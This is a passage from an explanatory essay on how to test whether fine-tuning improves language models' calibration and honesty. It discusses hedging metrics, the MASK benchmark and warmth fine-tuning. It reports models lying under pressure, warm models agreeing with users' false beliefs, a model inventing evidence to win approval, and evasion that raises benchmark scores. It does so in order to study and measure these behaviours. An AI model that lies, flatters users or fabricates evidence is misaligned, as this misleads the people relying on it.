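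Extra length isn't always necessary. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) shortened the traces before training and found that models kept up to 96% of the accuracy gained from the full ones, with up to 18 times as much accuracy per token. Testing models at several token limits would show whether one is better at every limit or only when it can write at length.

Repeated attempts also show what kind of improvement has occurred. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

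1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A base model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If fine-tuning raises the success rate per attempt to 80%, single answers become far more useful, but the base model could already solve the problem. Success in at least one of 16 attempts is an unsuitable measure for multiple-choice tests, since random guessing among four options achieves it 99% of the time.

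Sampling also reduces the effect of luck, which can be large on short tests. On AIME's 30 problems, a model with a true accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 9 points if it attempts each problem once. Repeated attempts give a better estimate of its accuracy on those problems, but testing whether the result holds for other problems requires a larger set.

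## Testing whether honesty improved

Scores on checkable tasks measure how often a model is right, but not whether it expresses doubt about answers it is likely to get wrong, or whether it would answer the same question differently in another setting. Both are harder to separate from style than accuracy is. A hedge, for example, is a choice of wording that also makes a claim about confidence, and a developer can train a model to write "probably" more often without making the word more informative. Similarly, a confident tone can discourage readers from finding errors without making the errors less common.

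An evaluator has to keep three properties apart:

- Accuracy is agreement between a model's answers and the facts.
- Calibration is agreement between the confidence a model expresses and how often it is right.
- Honesty, as the studies below test it, is agreement between what a model states and what it represents or "believes". Researchers infer the belief from the model's answers in a neutral setting or from its internal states.

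In the pasta example, the advice to drain the pasta early is inaccurate. If the answer includes the word "certainly", and the model is wrong half the time when it uses that word, the model is also badly calibrated. An evaluator can test its honesty by asking directly whether pasta cooks faster or slower at altitude. If the model answers "slower", its advice contradicts its belief, but if it answers "faster", it is honestly mistaken.

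### Forty hedges in a hundred answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, gets 60 right and hedges 40. The table compares hedges spread at random with hedges placed mostly on wrong answers.

| | Random hedges | Well-placed hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 16 of 40 (40%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Right answers with a hedge | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| Accuracy of hedged answers | 60% | 20% |
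| Accuracy of unhedged answers | 60% | 87% |

Both models use 40 hedges and have 60% accuracy. An arena that adjusted for the number of hedges would also treat them alike. But only the second model's hedges help a reader decide which answers to check.

The Brier score does distinguish random hedges from well-placed ones. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If readers take a hedged answer to mean a 30% chance of being right and an unhedged one to mean 90%, random hedging scores 0.33 and well-placed hedging scores 0.14. With these values, a model that never hedged would also score 0.33, so random hedging doesn't improve the score.

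Calibration alone doesn't guarantee useful hedges. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and attached "60% sure" to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24, but its hedges wouldn't help readers tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

### Matching hedges to the model's own consistency

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, fine-tuned models to hedge according to how consistently they answer. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, needs no information about which answers are correct. It builds the training data as follows:

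1. The model answers each question ten times, with random sampling.
2. For each answer, another model estimates what share of the other nine agree with it or at least don't contradict it. This share is the confidence C.
3. A table based on psychological research converts C into a phrase. If six of the other nine answers are compatible, C is 0.67 and the phrase is "likely". Above 0.9 it is "certain".
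4. A language model works the phrase into the answer, and the original model trains on the result.

To evaluate the models, Eikema and colleagues had GPT-5 estimate how decisive each answer sounds, on a scale D from 0 to 1. For an answer that makes a single claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|.

They averaged this within ten bands of confidence and then across the bands. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its wording fits its consistent answers but not its inconsistent ones. The table shows the results on PopQA, a set of difficult factual questions.

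| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks for uncertainty | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The middle column is the best evidence that the tuning changed more than the models' tone. The prompt made the models hedge, but those hedges matched the models' consistency only slightly better than no hedges did. The tuned models' hedges varied with how consistent their answers were. The OLMo 2 13B model's gains carried over to two other sets of questions, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77. Training it with a different vocabulary, such as "maybe" and "good chance", worked equally well.

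Fine-tuning changed the answers little. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points on the three sets of questions, and the tuned model spread its answers over the alternatives much as the original did. The main change was in the model's stated confidence. By the editor's test this is a change of substance, even though the model still named the same people and places.

A model can be faithful in this sense without being calibrated. If it gives the same wrong answer all ten times, the method trains it to call that answer "certain". Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their models can be confidently wrong, and they didn't report whether the tuned hedges predict errors. An evaluator would need to check this separately, with a table like the one for the 40 hedges.

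The phrases for low confidence are also too strong. The tuned 13B model called more than half of its PopQA answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". Ten scattered answers show that the model has no stable answer, and "I don't know" would express that better than naming a film's director and calling the claim impossible.

### Rhetoric that outruns the evidence

A model can also overstate its case through rhetoric. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tried to measure this in 225 argumentative texts, with 75 each from human experts, human non-experts and language models. A language model marked rhetorical devices, such as groups of three parallel phrases, and two kinds of hedge. "Genuine" hedges, such as "may" or "some studies suggest", limit a claim or refer to evidence. "Performed" hedges have the tone of caution without limiting anything. The main measure is

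divergence = (rhetorical devices × performed hedges) / (genuine hedges + 1),

with each quantity counted per sentence.

The models' texts averaged 0.017, compared with 0.009 for the experts and 0.012 for the non-experts. Performed hedges appeared about twice as often in the models' texts as in either human group's. Genuine hedges were more common in the models' texts than in the non-experts', but the comparison isn't quite fair because the models' prompts told them to engage honestly with uncertainty, and the people had no such instruction.

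Distinguishing the two kinds of hedge is useful because a model that used more performed hedges would sound careful without making more cautious claims. But the measure uses only the wording. Bakhshi didn't check whether the claims were true or well supported, so a genuine hedge on a well-established fact counts the same as one on a guess. Oddly, a text that makes sweeping claims with no performed hedges scores zero, however weak its evidence. The score is better treated as a description of style that may help find overstated passages for someone to check. The study also has no base models, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning produced the pattern, and Bakhshi didn't formally test how well the annotating model agreed with human readers.

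### A belief and a statement under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test honesty by comparing two of a model's answers with each other. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. The test has three steps:

1. The model receives a scenario that gives it a reason to state something false. It may have to write a press statement for a client whom the truth would embarrass, for instance.
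2. Without the scenario, the model answers a neutral question about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, it also answers two related questions. If all the answers are consistent, they count as its belief.
3. A judge model identifies the position taken in each response, and a program compares the positions.

A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. If the model avoids taking a position, or has no consistent belief, the example goes into a separate category. Accuracy instead compares the belief with the true answer, so a model that states a wrong poverty rate that it believes is inaccurate but honest. False statements alone therefore don't prove dishonesty. The model that Wen and colleagues trained to win approval invented evidence, but it may not have known the right answer.

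Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Factual tests are therefore a poor substitute for honesty tests. When tested, GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%.

Newer models do much better. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *MASK* page scores each model as 100 minus its percentage of lies on a private set of 500 examples. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking scores 95.33, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 60.07, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scores 44.53. The top score is 96.28, barely higher than the 96.13 on Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard in September 2025. With so little room left to improve, the benchmark can no longer separate the best models well.

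Part of the improvement may be specific to the test, because the scenarios were chosen to work on seven models from 2024, not on later ones. In some scenarios, the model is also told outright to produce disinformation. A model that complies makes a false statement, but it may be following the instruction rather than trying to deceive the person who gave it. The intention to mislead is inferred from the scenario rather than measured.

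The score also treats evasion as not lying. Scale Labs reports that 25% to 35% of responses are evasive or come from models without a clear belief. Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's results as follows:

| | Honest | Evasive or no belief | Lies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 30% | 30% | 70 |
| After | 40% | 50% | 10% | 90 |

The score rises by 20 points, although the model states its belief no more often than before. It may have learned to refuse, or its beliefs may have become less consistent. Honest responses as a percentage of honest responses and lies combined would also rise, from 57% to 80%. Evaluators should therefore publish the shares of honest responses, lies, and responses that are neither.

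In the LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of the developers defends the score by arguing that a model that always evades tells no outright lies. The developer concedes in the same comment that leaving out a relevant truth can mislead people, and that the benchmark counts this as evasion. For users, "I can't comment on that" is very different from a sales pitch that omits a known defect.

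Ren and colleagues also tried to make two older Llama 2 models more honest. Training a small set of extra weights to push the models' internal states towards honesty raised their scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised them by 12.2 and 8.8 points. As with capability, an evaluator should give the original model a good prompt before crediting fine-tuning with an improvement.

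### Training a model to be warm

In MASK, the pressure to make a false statement comes from the scenario. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that fine-tuning for a friendly style can also make models state more falsehoods. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and had a model rewrite the chatbots' replies in a warmer tone while trying to keep the content. They then fine-tuned five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, on the new replies. The dataset contained 1,617 conversations, according to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

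The warm models made more errors on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase on these plain questions was 7.43 points, which is below the 10 to 30 points mentioned in the paper's summary.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions. When a user expressed sadness, the gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When a user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. About two thirds of that 11-point gap was already there on plain questions, where the user had offered no opinion, so agreement with users is only part of the problem.

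Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers tested whether warmth was responsible for the warm models' higher error rates. They fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the test conditions. This is strong evidence that neither the conversations nor the training procedure caused the increase.

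Shorter answers and a general loss of ability do not explain the result either. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99. Scores on general knowledge and grade-school mathematics stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models had evidently kept most of their abilities, so an evaluator who ran only those two tests would have seen little wrong.

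The training may have changed more than style. Ibrahim and colleagues count "validating language" as part of warmth, which can include endorsing what the user said ("You're right") as well as expressing sympathy ("That sounds hard"). If the rewritten replies contained more endorsements, the models learned to agree from the training data. The researchers also point out that the warm and cold replies may differ in other ways. A sharper test would add greetings and sympathy while leaving every judgement of the user's claims word for word the same.

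The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't by itself establish dishonesty. An evaluator could test for dishonesty by applying MASK's comparison to each question. If a warm model answers Paris when the question is neutral but London when the user suggests London, it has contradicted its own belief. If it gives the wrong answer both times, it has become less accurate. The experiment's average error rates count both kinds of error together.

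In the earlier version, the researchers also used an instruction, without any training, to get warmer answers from two of the original models. Errors rose again, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B when users stated false beliefs, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. A warm model poses a second risk if its friendly tone makes its answers slightly more believable, whether or not they are correct.

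### What a model represents and what it answers

A model's answer to a neutral question may not reveal everything relevant that the model has computed. Researchers can also use a probe, a simple classifier used to predict a fact, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal states. Laubrock compared probes with the models' answers in six model families, before and after fine-tuning.

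To compare them on one scale, Laubrock used d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity from psychology. In one task, a model judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Let AUC be the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text. Then

d′ = √2 · z(AUC),

where z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If the scores put 76% of such pairs in the right order, d′ is about 1. At 50%, which is chance, it is 0, and at 24% it is about −1, which means that the model tends to find human texts more AI-like than AI texts. Since d′ depends only on the order of the scores, a general reluctance to answer "AI" doesn't affect it. This makes it suitable for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, which may use a different threshold.

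The authorship task used German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries. Probes separated the human and AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' own answers separated them much less well, and fine-tuning lowered the d′ of those answers by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). The average of the published values fell from 0.09, which is close to guessing, to −0.25, which is slightly worse than guessing. This corresponds to ordering about 52% of pairs correctly before fine-tuning and 43% after it.

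The probes may have picked up only differences in vocabulary, since classifiers that used just word frequencies did at least as well. A probe learns from labelled examples which differences matter, so its success doesn't show that the model connected those differences with authorship. Information that a probe can decode from a model is weaker evidence of a belief than a consistent answer to a question.

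Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on another task, in which the models judged whether negated statements about geography were true. One true example was "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In every base model, a probe reached a d′ of 4.54, the highest possible with this number of statements. The table shows the d′ of the models' answers.

| Model | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
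| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Fine-tuning corrected the answers of the four base models that had misjudged negation. The other two already ordered essentially every pair correctly, and one of them became slightly worse. The figures for the two Gemma base models are less reliable because those models assigned most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False".

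The fine-tuning data may explain the difference between the tasks. Laubrock searched the data for OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement is true, but none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. To test the explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements of news articles. Adding the judgements raised d′ from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper passages but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chat messages. The features that indicate AI authorship in news apparently indicate human authorship in chat messages. Probes could still distinguish AI-written from human-written chat messages about as well as before, so the new examples had mainly changed how the model used information it already represented.

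Laubrock considers the results partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, since fine-tuning mostly did not change how the models represented the texts. The support is only partial because the negation repair also changed how some models represented the statement itself, most clearly in OLMo 2. Even where the representation stayed the same, some answers changed from false to true or from true to false, which is a change of substance rather than style, regardless of where the knowledge came from. The models have only 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in larger models.

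The results also show a weakness in inferring a model's beliefs from its answers to neutral questions. The Apertus base model answered "False" to almost every negated statement, without any pressure to lie. A test like MASK could treat this consistent answer as the model's belief and classify a wrong answer as an honest mistake, even though the probe shows that the model had already computed enough to answer correctly. After fine-tuning, the same test would show higher accuracy but unchanged honesty, even though the model's answers matched its internal states much more closely than before.
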